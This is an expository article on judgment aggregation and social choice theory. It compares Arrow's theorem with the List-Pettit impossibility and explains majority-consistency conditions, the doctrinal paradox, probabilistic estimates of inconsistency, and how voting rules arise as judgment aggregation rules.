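Each person answers the question the same way in both profiles, but the group's answer changes. This violates judgment independence but not Arrow's condition, which allows the group's answer to depend on each person's full comparison of a and b, including whether they are indifferent.

Unanimity changes in a similar way. Arrow requires the group to prefer a to b when everyone strictly prefers a. The judgment condition requires the group to judge a at least as good as b whenever everyone does, even if some people are indifferent.

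The two theorems also define a dictator differently. Arrow's dictator determines the group's ranking of two alternatives only when the dictator strictly prefers one of them. Suppose the group follows person 1's ranking and lets person 2 break person 1's ties. This rule meets Arrow's conditions, and person 1 is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but the group's judgment set is not always the same as person 1's. The theorem about judgments does not apply to this rule because the rule violates judgment independence.

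Nehring and Puppe therefore call Nehring's earlier theorem for rankings with ties only "pseudo-Arrowian". Dokow and Holzman derive Arrow's full theorem in a separate paper that extends the framework to allow abstentions on some questions.

### Is independence a reasonable requirement?

The impossibility depends heavily on independence, and critics have questioned whether a group should accept that condition. Some early theorems used a stronger condition called *systematicity*, which adds that the rule must treat all propositions alike. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, uses a simple example to argue against it. Two people disagree about whether to balance the budget, and the group sides with the first, who is in favour. If the first person also favours legalising marijuana and the second opposes it, systematicity requires the group to favour legalising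 it too.

Independence alone has no such consequence, and Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, considers it easier to defend. The objection is that it makes the group ignore people's reasons. Compare the court in the contract case with a second court:

| | First court: contract, breach, liable | Second court: contract, breach, liable |
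|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes, no, no | no, no, no |
| Judge 2 | no, yes, no | no, no, no |
| Judge 3 | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |

Judges 1 and 2 reject liability in both courts. In the first court, they do so for opposite reasons, and a majority supports each premise. In the second, a majority rejects both premises. Independence still requires both courts to reach the same verdict.

One remedy is to vote on the premises and deduce the conclusions from the results. Endriss shows that this premise-based procedure always gives complete and consistent answers if the premises are the agenda's simple propositions and include every simple proposition that appears in a conclusion. The procedure still decides each premise independently, and only the conclusions lose independence.

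The argument for limiting independence to simple propositions is that the agenda can express no further reasons for them, whereas a vote on "p or q" hides which of the two a person accepts. Mongin's 2008 paper proves that this limited form of independence still leads to dictatorship on certain agendas if the rule must also respect unanimity on every proposition, including compound ones. One such agenda contains three simple propositions together with the compound propositions "at least one of them is true" and "all of them are true".

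On Mongin's reading, the unanimity condition is then responsible for the impossibility. The condition can be questioned because, in the safety device example, a vote on the premises would overrule the three workers' unanimous rejection, but they had not agreed on any reason for it. *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin 2007) extends this approach by identifying exactly when applying independence only to the premises still leads to a dictatorship or an oligarchy.

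Defenders of independence mainly point to the problems that arise without it. Mongin considers protection against manipulation the best argument for it. If the group decides each question separately and extra support never hurts a proposition, a person who wants the group to agree with them on as many questions as possible has no reason to misreport their judgments. Under the premise-based procedure, someone may gain by lying about a premise to secure a conclusion. Nehring and Puppe add that independent rules need little information, resemble the yes-or-no votes that groups already use, and give results that do not depend on the order of the questions.

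The complaint about ignored reasons has less force for rankings, because no comparison of two alternatives is a premise for the others in the way a contract is a premise for liability. As Nehring and Puppe explain, Arrow had a separate motive for independence in rankings, because he held that only the order of a person's preferences is meaningful. Under the Borda count, the position of c can affect the order of a and b, as if the number of alternatives between them measured strength of preference. Someone who thinks this number is informative has a reason to reject independence for rankings as well.

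Independence also depends on how we divide an opinion into questions. Nehring and Puppe describe rankings with ties by a different agenda. Voters judge, for each set of alternatives, whether it forms a bottom section of the ranking, meaning some alternative together with everything no better than it. A voter who ranks abc accepts {c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. On this agenda, majority voting on each question is always consistent for an odd number of voters. In the Condorcet profile, only {a, b, c} has majority support, so the result is a three-way tie. Nehring and Puppe leave it to the reader to judge whether this solves Arrow's problem. The rule meets independence on the new agenda but violates Arrow's version, because a voter's answers about bottom sections depend on where they place every alternative.

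## When majority voting gives consistent results

Rankings can produce an inconsistent majority judgment on the preference agenda, but the same rankings cannot do so on Nehring and Puppe's agenda of bottom sections. The agendas differ in how many answers it takes to create an inconsistency. A cycle on the preference agenda takes three. On the agenda of bottom sections, a judgment is inconsistent only if it accepts two sets neither of which contains the other, or denies that the full set of alternatives is a bottom section.

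### The two-member test

When the number of people is odd and at least three, the majority judgment is consistent in every profile exactly when no minimally inconsistent subset of the agenda has more than two members.

Majority voting cannot accept both propositions in an inconsistent pair. Each would need a majority, and any two majorities of the same group share at least one person. That person would have accepted both propositions, which the rationality constraint forbids.

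Three majorities need not have anyone in common. Suppose a minimally inconsistent set contains three or more propositions, and pick three of them. Divide the people into three groups, each smaller than half the total, and let each group reject a different one of the three propositions and accept the rest of the set. Each group's judgments are consistent, because removing any one proposition from the set removes the inconsistency. But a majority accepts each proposition, so majority voting accepts the entire inconsistent set.

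Endriss credits this result to Nehring and Puppe, who stated it in terms of *median spaces*. A list of permitted judgment sets is a median space if, for any three sets on the list, their majority judgment is also on the list. Checking all groups of three is therefore enough to show whether the majority judgment will always be permitted for every larger odd number. The contract case is not a median space, because yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no and no-yes-no are all permitted but their majority, yes-yes-no, is not.

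In *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*, Grandi and Endriss work with constraints instead of inconsistent sets. A *literal* is a proposition or its negation, and a *clause* is a list of literals joined by "or". Each clause forbids the combination of answers that makes all its literals false. Majority voting always respects a constraint if and only if the constraint is equivalent to a set of clauses with at most two literals each.

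| Case | Clause | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | not "a over b", or not "b over c", or "a over c" | the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a |
| Ranking | "a over b", or "b over c", or not "a over c" | the opposite cycle |
| Contract | not liable, or contract | liability without a contract |
| Contract | not liable, or breach | liability without a breach |
| Contract | no contract, or no breach, or liable | contract and breach without liability |

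Neither case passes, because the three-literal clauses cannot be shortened. Dropping a literal from a ranking clause would rule out a genuine ranking as well as the cycle. Dropping one from the last contract clause would rule out a pattern that the doctrine allows.

The table also shows that the court's majority judgments can be inconsistent in only one way, which is to find both a contract and a breach but deny liability. The majorities will never find a defendant liable without also finding a contract and a breach, because two-literal clauses always survive a majority vote.

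Some linked questions pass the test. Suppose a council votes separately on whether to spend at least one million, at least two million and at least three million on a road. A yes to a larger sum implies a yes to each smaller one, and each implication involves only two literals. The majority judgment is therefore always coherent, and it gives the amount favoured by the middle councillor.

### When the group and its members face different constraints

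The test assumes a single constraint for individuals and group. In the 2018 model that separates rationality from feasibility, Endriss proves that majority voting always gives a feasible result if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The rationality constraint entails the feasibility constraint, so any judgment set a person may hold is one the group could adopt.
2. Take any clause with three or more literals that follows from the feasibility constraint and would stop following if we dropped a literal. Some clause with at most two literals must follow from the rationality constraint and entail it.

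The first condition is necessary because everyone might submit the same judgment set, and if that set is not feasible for the group, the unanimous result is infeasible too. Endriss gives the example of a five-member council with three projects and money for only two. Each councillor must support at least one project but may ignore the budget, and one of them supports all three. The projects receive four, three and three votes, so the majority funds all three.

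A second example, with five questions, shows how the theorem goes beyond the simpler test. Each person must accept at least one of questions 1 and 2, and at least one of questions 3, 4 and 5. The group only has to accept at least one of questions 1, 2 and 3. Both constraints contain a three-literal clause that cannot be shortened, yet majority voting is safe. The following profile illustrates this:

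| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Person 2 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Person 3 | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | no | no | no |

The majority rejects questions 3, 4 and 5, which breaks the rule that bound the individuals. But the majority judgment always meets the group's own constraint. Everyone accepts question 1 or question 2, so there cannot be majorities against both.

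This does not help elections much. Suppose a group tries to avoid cycles by asking only for a winner and not for a full ranking. The first condition then holds, since every ranking has a top alternative. But any answers to two different pairwise questions fit some ranking, so the ranking constraint implies no two-literal clause that could satisfy the second condition.

### Lining up the alternatives or the people

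Even when the agenda fails the test, majority voting can give consistent results if people's opinions meet certain conditions. The economist Duncan Black found the best-known of these conditions in 1948. A profile of rankings is *single-peaked* if we can arrange the alternatives from left to right so that each voter likes them less and less as we move away from the voter's favourite in either direction. With the alternatives in the order a, b, c, this allows the rankings abc, bac, bca and cba, and excludes the two that put b last.

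On the preference agenda, "a over b" implies "a over c" in all four of these rankings, and "a over c" implies "b over c". Each implication is a two-literal clause, and together they exclude both cycles. The same holds for any three alternatives on a longer line. Single-peakedness thus replaces the troublesome constraint with one that passes the test, and the majority ranking of an odd number of voters is also single-peaked.

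For example, all four rankings among Condorcet's sixty voters are single-peaked when the candidates are placed in the order a, c, b. If we line up the voters by their favourites in that order, 23 favour a, 18 favour c and 19 favour b, so the two middle voters both favour c, the Condorcet winner. But in the three-voter cycle, each alternative is some voter's last choice, so none can be in the middle of a single-peaked order.

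List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, instead orders the people from left to right. A profile satisfies *unidimensional alignment* if, in some such order, each proposition has all its supporters on one side and all its opponents on the other.

The three judges in the contract case cannot stand in such an order. Judge 2 alone denies the contract, judge 1 alone denies the breach, and judge 3 alone finds liability. A judge who is alone on a question must stand at one end of the line, and there are only two ends. If judge 2 rejects everything instead, an order exists:

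| | Judge 3 | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Breach? | yes | no | no | no |
| Liable? | yes | no | no | no |

The majority judgment is now the same as that of judge 1, who stands in the middle. When supporters fill one end of the line and the number of people is odd, they form a majority exactly when they include the middle person. The middle person therefore agrees with the majority on every question, and the majority judgment is consistent because that person's judgment is. With an even number, the group accepts whatever the two middle people both accept, and the vote is tied on any question where they differ.

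List describes alignment as similar in spirit to Black's condition, single-peakedness, but for rankings neither implies the other. The rankings abc, cab and cba are aligned in that order, but they are not single-peaked because each alternative comes last once. The rankings bcda, cbad and bacd are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, d, but they are not aligned, because each voter disagrees with both others about some pair and so cannot be the middle voter in an aligned order. Their majority ranking is bcad, which no voter submitted. Alignment guarantees that the majority adopts one person's whole opinion, whereas Black's condition guarantees only that the middle voter's favourite wins.

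On List's interpretation, alignment could arise outside a constructed example when people agree on what they are disagreeing about, such as position on a scale from liberal to conservative, even if they disagree about every answer. Each proposition then has a threshold on the scale where people switch between accepting and rejecting it. Judges on a court could be aligned in this way if they differed only in how much proof they demanded and all found the evidence for a contract stronger than the evidence for a breach. They would not be aligned if two of them doubted different premises, as in the original case.

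### Weaker conditions on opinions

In *Majority voting on restricted domains*, Dietrich and List (2010) relax alignment in several ways. *Unidimensional orderedness* requires only that the supporters of each proposition stand next to one another. In their example, people on the left accept higher government spending, people on the right want more spent on defence, and only those in the middle accept that higher government spending would justify spending more on defence, so the supporters of that conditional have non-supporters on both sides. Under this condition, the majority accepts only propositions that the middle person accepts, so its judgments are still consistent.

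They also order the propositions, for example from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic about climate change. *Single-plateauedness* requires the propositions each person accepts to form an unbroken stretch of this order, and *single-canyonedness* requires the same of the propositions each person rejects. These distinctions matter only when people leave questions unanswered, since all four conditions are equivalent for complete and consistent judgment sets.

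Requiring a single order is often too restrictive, since someone may be left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones. Dietrich and List therefore let the order vary from one group of linked questions to another, provided that each minimally inconsistent set has its own order.

Their most general condition requires no order. A profile is *value-restricted* if every minimally inconsistent set contains two propositions that no person accepts together. The majority then cannot accept every proposition in such a set because, as before, the majorities for those two propositions would overlap, and somebody would accept both.

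In the contract case, the set to check is "contract", "breach" and "not liable". Only a judge who finds liability accepts both "contract" and "breach". Only a judge who finds a contract but no breach accepts both "contract" and "not liable", and only one who finds a breach but no contract accepts both "breach" and "not liable". The majority judgments are therefore consistent whenever no judge holds at least one of these three opinions. Changing judge 2's answers worked because it left no judge who found a breach but no contract.

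The condition has the same effect on rankings. A cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a requires voters with each of the rankings abc, bca and cab, and the opposite cycle requires acb, cba and bac. Value restriction holds if at least one ranking is missing from each group. Dietrich and List prove that, for complete and consistent judgments, this is equivalent to a condition that the economist Amartya Sen had already found for preferences. Sen's condition requires that any three alternatives include one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks in the middle, or one that nobody ranks last. Sen's condition covers both Black's condition and alignment.

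All these conditions are sufficient for consistency but not necessary, because they ignore how many people hold each opinion. If six of nine judges reject everything and the other three hold the opinions from the original case, the profile is not value-restricted, but the majority rejects everything, which is consistent.

Dietrich and List add a reason to care about majority voting. It is the only rule that can always be consistent, treat all people alike, treat acceptance and rejection alike, and apply to every profile in which people judge only one proposition, with some accepting it, some rejecting it and others abstaining. If majority voting gives inconsistent results anywhere in a range of profiles that includes these, no other rule can meet all four requirements on that range.

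### How often inconsistency is expected

Guilbaud calculated that the probability of a cycle among three alternatives rises from 5.6 percent with three voters to just under 9 percent in very large electorates, assuming that voters choose independently and every ranking is equally likely. List (2002) makes the same calculation for the contract case in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, with four equally likely patterns of answers. Three judges can form 64 profiles, and the majority's answers are inconsistent in six of them, or 9.4 percent. The probability approaches 25 percent as the court grows.

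In a large court, each premise has an even chance of majority support, so both have it a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the judges accept both premises, so a majority for liability is almost impossible. As the court grows, the probability of inconsistent majority judgments therefore approaches one quarter.

List also varied the probabilities slightly, still assuming that judges answer independently and have the same probabilities as one another. The first column below gives the chance that a judge accepts both premises, only the contract, only the breach, or neither:

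| Chance of each pattern (percent) | 3 judges | 51 judges | 1,501 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 9.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25% |
| 26, 25, 25, 24 | 9.8% | 31.0% | 61.0% | 100% |
| 24, 27, 25, 24 | 9.7% | 24.1% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 49, 20, 20, 11 | 11.8% | 55.3% | 78.1% | 100% |
| 51, 20, 20, 9 | 12.2% | 44.1% | 21.9% | 0% |

As the number of judges grows, the probability of inconsistency approaches 100 percent if each premise has more than 50 percent expected support but fewer than 50 percent of judges are expected to accept both. It approaches zero if expected support for either premise is below 50 percent, or if more than 50 percent of judges are expected to accept both. The equal-chances figure of 25 percent is a special case, and a change of one or two percentage points can move the limit to zero or 100 percent, although the same change hardly matters for a court of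 three.

When the chances are unequal, the probability of a cycle also approaches one or zero as the electorate grows, but List argues that ordinary competence affects the two problems differently. If each voter is slightly more likely to put the correct option first than any other, the probability of a cycle among three options approaches zero. But suppose that there was a contract and a breach, and that each judge has an independent 60 percent chance of recognising each. About 60 percent of judges will accept each premise, but only about 36 percent will accept both, so a large court's majority judgments are almost certain to be inconsistent.

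With two premises, inconsistency disappears in large courts once competence on each premise exceeds about 71 percent, the square root of one half. With ten premises, the threshold is about 93 percent. Inconsistency also disappears if at least one premise is false, provided judges are right more often than not. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a judge's answers on the two premises are independent. If judges who are right about the contract are always right about the breach, there is no inconsistency.

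*The Semi-random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* (Liu and Xia, 2022) extends this work to any number of premises and any logical link between premises and conclusion. Its model lets people's underlying tendencies differ and be correlated in any way, and adds independent random variation to each person's answers. If every pattern of answers has at least some minimum probability, the worst-case chance of inconsistency in a contract case with three or more judges either shrinks exponentially as the number of judges grows or does not shrink towards zero.

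Data on real elections suggest that cycles are rare in politics. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025) examines 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and reports no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. However, *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) identifies a cycle in a poll on whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister.

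Majority voting gives less consistent results on other kinds of ranking data. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) analyses a collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. One alternative beats all the others in pairwise votes in 86 percent of the whole collection, but in only 37 percent of the city rankings. The lack of such a winner doesn't always imply a cycle, because pairwise votes can also be tied. In another 8 percent of the collection, an alternative loses to none of the others but ties with at least one. In the remaining 6 percent, and in 35 percent of the city rankings, every alternative loses to another, which implies a cycle.

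No comparable counts exist for linked judgments. Liu and Xia attribute this to a lack of datasets, because courts and similar bodies decide relatively few cases and often need privacy. List cites indirect evidence from a 1990 California referendum, in which fewer than 6 percent of sampled voters supported the winning combination of results on three environmental propositions. The result was consistent, since no rule linked the three propositions to a further conclusion. But a separate vote on the winning combination would presumably have failed, and the majorities would then have contradicted one another.

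## Whether judgments can be treated as preferences

The preference agenda turns every ranking into a set of judgments. To go in the other direction, we first have to decide what the alternatives are. Dietrich and List point out that single propositions are unsuitable, because alternatives must be mutually exclusive and propositions usually aren't. A court can find both a contract and a breach, whereas an election for one post cannot have two winners. Whole judgment sets do exclude one another, and together they cover every permitted result. The contract case then becomes an election with four candidates:

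| Alternative | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? | Held by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | Judge 3 |
| B | yes | no | no | Judge 1 |
| C | no | yes | no | Judge 2 |
| D | no | no | no | nobody |

### What the ballots leave out

List and Pettit considered this translation in 2004. They treated each judge's judgment set as that judge's favourite, but noted that the judges had not said how they would rank the rest. Dietrich and List make the same objection. A preference aggregation rule needs each person's ranking of all the alternatives, but judgment aggregation collects only one judgment set from each. Judge 1's favourite is B, which leaves six ways to rank A, C and D below it without ties. The other two judges' favourites also leave six rankings each, so the three ballots are compatible with 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles of strict rankings.

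Information is missing even when the judgments started out as rankings. Three candidates allow six rankings, which become six permitted judgment sets on the preference agenda. If we treat those six sets as alternatives, there are 720 ways to rank them, and each voter has told us only which one comes first. Translating a ranking problem into judgments and back by this method therefore makes the problem larger.

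Dietrich and List's second objection is that the logical structure inside each judgment set disappears. A preference aggregation rule treats A, B, C and D as four unrelated objects, so it makes no use of the agreement between A and B about the contract. Arrow's independence condition would then apply to the group's ranking of A and B rather than to the question of whether there was a contract.

Even the assumption that people rank their own judgment set first is open to question, since believing that a defendant is liable is different from wanting the court to say so. Dietrich and List discuss the reverse objection to their embedding, that it turns preferences, which are desires, into beliefs. They reply that we could read a person's judgment set as the propositions that person desires, with "x is better than y" understood as "the group prefers x to y". This reading would also make it natural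 for people to rank their own judgment set first, but it would not determine how they rank the others.

Dietrich and List suspected that a reverse embedding would be hard to achieve, but they did not prove it impossible. They left it as a challenge to construct a useful one or show that none exists.

### Preferences based on the number of differing answers

One way to fill in the rankings is to assume that people prefer outcomes closer to their own judgments. The *Hamming distance* between two judgment sets is the number of questions they answer differently. Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, describe preferences based on this distance as the most prevalent kind in the literature, which needs some such assumption to study strategic voting. For the contract case, the distances are:

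| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, who holds B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge 2, who holds C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge 3, who holds A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Judge 1 therefore ranks B first and D second, with A and C tied for last. In pairwise votes, D beats A by two to one but loses to B and to C by the same margin. The other three contests are ties, so no alternative beats all the others. The results don't form a ranking with ties either, because B beats D and D beats A, but A and B tie.

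Now suppose judges 1 and 2 care only about the verdict. They are indifferent among B, C and D, and prefer all three to A. Then A loses to each of them by two to one. The judgment sets are the same as before, so a rule that uses only the judgment sets must give the same result in both situations.

The distances also depend on which questions we count. The answers about the contract and the breach already settle the verdict, so we could leave liability off the list and still have the same four outcomes. This brings A closer to B and C:

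| What the judges care about | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Pairwise results for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers | B, then D, then A and C | C, then D, then A and B | A, then B and C, then D | loses to D, ties with B and C |
| The two premises | B, then A and D, then C | C, then A and D, then B | A, then B and C, then D | beats B, C and D |
| Judges 1 and 2: the verdict; judge 3: all three answers | B, C and D, then A | B, C and D, then A | A, then B and C, then D | loses to B, C and D |

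If we remove the redundant question, A becomes the Condorcet winner and also has the smallest total distance. The defendant's liability could thus depend on whether we count the verdict as a separate point of disagreement. The logic of the case gives no reason to prefer either way of counting, so the reason has to come from what the judges care about.

Preferences based on distance can conflict with the majority judgment even when the questions have no logical links. Suppose five people answer three unrelated questions. Two say yes to all three, and each of the other three people says yes to a different question and no to the rest. Each question gets three yes votes, so the majority judgment is yes-yes-yes. But the other three people each disagree with that outcome on two questions and with no-no-no on only one, so no-no-no would win a direct vote between the two outcomes by three to two.

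If we allow any rankings with the judges' own sets on top, the two paradoxes can occur separately. Marengo, Settepanella and Zhang (2018), in *Towards a Unified Aggregation Framework for Preferences and Judgements*, report an example from List and Pettit in which the judges in the contract case have these rankings:

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Judge 1 | BCAD |
| Judge 2 | CABD |
| Judge 3 | ACBD |

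The pairwise majorities form the ranking CABD, so there is no cycle, although the majority judgment is inconsistent. Marengo and colleagues also give an example of the opposite case, in which three judges rank the outcomes DBCA, CDBA and BCDA. Majorities prefer D to B, B to C and C to D, which is a cycle. But the judges' first choices are D, C and B, so majorities reject the contract, the breach and liability, and these judgments are consistent.

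### Keeping the questions in the preferences

Marengo and colleagues accept that a judgment set doesn't determine a full ranking, but argue that one isn't necessary. They compare two alternatives only where the judge's answers give a reason to prefer one, and label each comparison with the question that gives the reason.

The comparisons follow two rules. If two alternatives differ on just one premise, the judge prefers the one that matches the judge's own answer to it. If they differ on the verdict, the judge prefers the one with the judge's own verdict. For the majority's answers in the contract case, the rules give these preferences:

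| Question | Majority's answer | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Contract? | yes | A over C, B over D |
| Breach? | yes | A over B, C over D |
| Liable? | no | B, C and D over A |

The court therefore prefers A to C because of the contract, C to D because of the breach, and D to A because of the verdict. Marengo and colleagues conclude that the Condorcet and doctrinal paradoxes arise for essentially the same reason.

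They also prove that with one conclusion, as here, a judgment set is logically consistent exactly when there is an alternative to which no other is preferred on any question, and which we can reach from every other alternative by a series of steps, each to a preferred one. With several conclusions, the same test applies to each in turn. The court's majority judgment fails the test because every alternative has another preferred to it. A loses to the others on the verdict, B loses to A on the breach, and on the contract C loses to A and D loses to B.

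This model meets both of Dietrich and List's objections. It needs no information beyond the judgment set, and the labels preserve enough of the logical structure for us to recover the judgment set from the comparisons. However, these comparisons are not preferences in Arrow's sense. Judge 1 prefers A to C because there was a contract, and prefers C to A because the defendant is not liable. No ranking allows both, yet judge 1's judgments are consistent. So a cycle in this model does not by itself show inconsistency, whereas a cycle in a single voter's preferences does. Marengo and colleagues present their model as a generalisation of the usual social choice framework, and judgment aggregation falls within this larger framework rather than the usual one.

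### Ranking propositions by truth

Single propositions can still serve as alternatives if the group isn't trying to choose one of them. Grossi's *From Preferences to Judgments and Back* ranks propositions by how true they are, using *many-valued logic*, in which a proposition can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1.

Grossi begins with a new translation of preferences into judgments. We can represent any ranking of a finite list of alternatives by numbers between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for better alternatives. The statement that y is at most as good as x becomes the implication "if y, then x", which holds when y's number is no higher than x's. For example, if a has 0.9 and b has 0.5, "if b, then a" holds and "if a, then b" does not. We don't have to require transitivity separately, because the ordering of numbers is already transitive.

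The reverse translation needs a way to handle compound propositions. In the logic that Grossi uses, "p and q" has the lower of the degrees of truth of p and q, and "p or q" has the higher. With only the degrees 0 and 1, these rules give ordinary logic, and a judgment set is a two-level ranking with accepted propositions above rejected ones. Grossi adds a proposition that is always true and one that is always false to mark the two levels. Without them, accepting every proposition would give the same ranking as rejecting every proposition, because all the propositions would be tied.

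Grossi then asks which propositions the majority places on the same level. Applied to the contract case, this gives:

| | Contract and breach level? | Contract and liability level? | Breach and liability level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | no | no | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

The majority gives liability the same rank as each premise but gives the premises different ranks, which is impossible in a ranking. Grossi therefore describes the discursive dilemma as another variant of Condorcet's paradox, in which equality of rank is no longer transitive.

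The result depends on asking whether two propositions are level. If we instead count how many judges place one above the other, as in ordinary pairwise voting, contract and breach tie at one vote each, and each beats liability by one vote to none. These results form a ranking, with the premises level and liability below them. The ranking is still wrong, because liability holds exactly when contract and breach both hold, so it should be level with the lower of the two. No condition in preference aggregation rules this out, so we have to add the logical constraint to the definition of a permitted ranking.

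The conditions on aggregation rules also need to change. Suppose judge 1 accepts the contract and rejects the breach, judge 2 accepts both, and judge 3 rejects both. The majority accepts only the contract, so it ranks the contract above the breach. If judge 3 now accepts both, the majority accepts both and ranks them equally. No judge's ranking of the two propositions has changed, because judge 3 ranked them equally before and after. Majority voting on each question therefore violates Arrow's independence condition here, although it satisfies the version for judgments.

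Grossi solves this by restating each condition in terms of whether people rank a proposition equal to the one that is always true. With these conditions, Grossi proves that no rule for p, q and "p and q" can satisfy unanimity, treat all propositions alike and avoid a dictator. The proof adapts Arrow's method, replacing coalitions that decide between two alternatives with coalitions that decide single propositions. The result is a theorem about judgments and does not follow from Arrow's theorem.

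### How far Arrow's theorem reaches

According to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), it is unclear how judgment aggregation and preference aggregation are related because List and Pettit's original theorem does not overlap with Arrow's. For judgments about rankings, however, Porello derives List and Pettit's impossibility result from Arrow's theorem by translating both the rankings and the conditions on the aggregation rule.

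For strict rankings, the connection is easy to see. Suppose a rule always produces a ranking, treats all people alike, and treats all propositions alike in the strong sense that includes independence. When everyone places x above y, the rule must either agree with them for every pair or reverse them for every pair. If it agrees, it meets all of Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator and does not treat people alike. If it reverses them, turning every collective ranking upside down gives a new rule that meets Arrow's conditions and therefore has a dictator. The original rule then always gives the reverse of that person's ranking, so it doesn't treat people alike either.

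This derivation applies only to judgments about rankings. The contract case shows why it can't extend to every agenda. On that agenda, the unanimity rule, which accepts a proposition only if every judge does, meets the judgment versions of Arrow's four conditions without a dictator. Suppose we could translate the contract case into Arrow's model, with at least three alternatives, so that every condition matched its counterpart and dictators matched dictators. Arrow's theorem would then imply that no such rule exists, contradicting the example.

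Any reverse embedding of the contract case must therefore change something, so it cannot be an exact counterpart of the embedding that Dietrich and List built for strict rankings. Preferences based on Hamming distance restrict what voters may submit, because a judge can have only four of the 75 possible rankings of the four outcomes, counting those with ties. Grossi changes the conditions, and Marengo and colleagues change what counts as a preference. Some other reverse embedding might still be useful.

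### Models that cover both

Another approach starts from a model broad enough for both kinds of problem. The economist Robert Wilson proposed one in 1975, in *On the Theory of Aggregation*, well before judgment aggregation had a name. In Wilson's model, as Dietrich and List describe it, a group forms yes-or-no views on several issues from its members' views, and some combinations of answers are not feasible. Rankings and the contract case both fit this model because it specifies only which combinations are feasible, not why.

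Rubinstein and Fishburn proposed a more algebraic model in 1986. They arrange individual views in a table, with one row for each person and one column for each issue, and study ways to combine the rows into a single summary row. Each entry in the summary depends only on its own column, which is the independence condition again. The entries can be numbers as well as yes-or-no answers. For example, if each row divides a budget into percentages, averaging every column gives a summary that also adds up to 100 percent. If yes is 1, no is 0, and the arithmetic sets 1 + 1 = 0, adding up each column gives the parity rule.

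Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the work of Nehring and Puppe back to these two models. Dokow and Holzman also used Wilson's model. In lecture slides, Grossi distinguishes two "souls" of judgment aggregation: the abstract approach of Wilson and these later authors, and the approach based on formal logic, which Grossi associates with Dietrich and List.

Wilson's approach takes as basic which combinations are feasible, while Dietrich and List's takes as basic which propositions entail others. In ordinary logic, each determines the other, because a set of propositions entails p exactly when it is inconsistent with "not p". Dietrich and List's model also allows some unusual logics in which consistency doesn't determine entailment. They can therefore represent Wilson's model within theirs, but they note that translating their model into Wilson's may lose some information about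 entailment.

Writers who call judgment aggregation "more general" usually mean that it covers more subjects. As Mongin puts it, the aggregation rule applies to judgments of all kinds, not only to judgments of preference. The standard form of judgment aggregation is still limited to yes-or-no answers. *Numerical Judgment Aggregation* (Smits 2025) extends it to numerical judgments about general variables.

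Judgment aggregation covers more subjects than preference aggregation, but its ballots can contain less information. In the contract case, a judge submits one of four possible judgment sets, whereas a strict ranking of the same four outcomes is one of 24. Judgment aggregation can also represent those rankings, but only with a different agenda of six questions such as "is A better than B?" The court would have to ask its judges those questions separately, because their findings about the contract and the breach do not show how they rank the outcomes.

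## Voting rules as special cases of judgment aggregation rules

Since any ranking can be written as a judgment set, we can use any judgment aggregation rule to run an election. We translate the voters' rankings into answers on the preference agenda, apply the rule, and elect the alternative that the group's judgment set places above all others. If the rule returns several tied judgment sets, the top alternative of each is a tied winner. A judgment rule *reproduces* a voting rule if both select the same winners for every profile.

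Lang and Slavkovik (2013) used this method to compare the two kinds of rule in *Judgment Aggregation Rules and Voting Rules*. They applied each judgment rule under two different constraints on the group's answers, and often obtained two well-known voting rules from the same judgment rule.

### Two constraints on the group's answers

Under the ranking constraint, the group must rank all the alternatives. An election needs only a winner, so the group can adopt the weaker *winner constraint*, which requires one alternative to be above all the others. For three alternatives, the constraint is (aPb ∧ aPc) ∨ (bPa ∧ bPc) ∨ (cPa ∧ cPb). In Lang and Slavkovik's version, the answers comparing the losers with each other can be anything, including a cycle. With four alternatives, 32 combinations of answers meet the winner constraint and 24 meet the ranking constraint. The weaker constraint applies only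 to the group, because each voter still submits a ranking.

The results below assume an odd number of voters, so that no pairwise vote ends in a tie. The majority judgment then meets the winner constraint exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

### Four rules that stay close to the majority

When the constraint rules out the majority judgment, a group can still look for the permitted judgment set closest to it. There are several ways to measure closeness, and the literature uses several names for each resulting rule:

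| Rule | Permitted judgment sets it picks | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Max-set rule | Those that agree with the majority on as many questions as possible, in the sense that no other permitted set keeps all these agreements and adds more | Maximal sub-agenda rule, Condorcet set |
| Max-num rule | Those that agree with the majority on the largest number of questions | Endpoint rule, generalised Slater rule |
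| Median rule | Those with the most total agreement with individuals' answers | Max-sum rule, generalised Kemeny rule |
| Ranked-agenda rule | Those we get by accepting the majority's answers from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that conflict with answers already accepted | Greedy-max rule, support-based rule |

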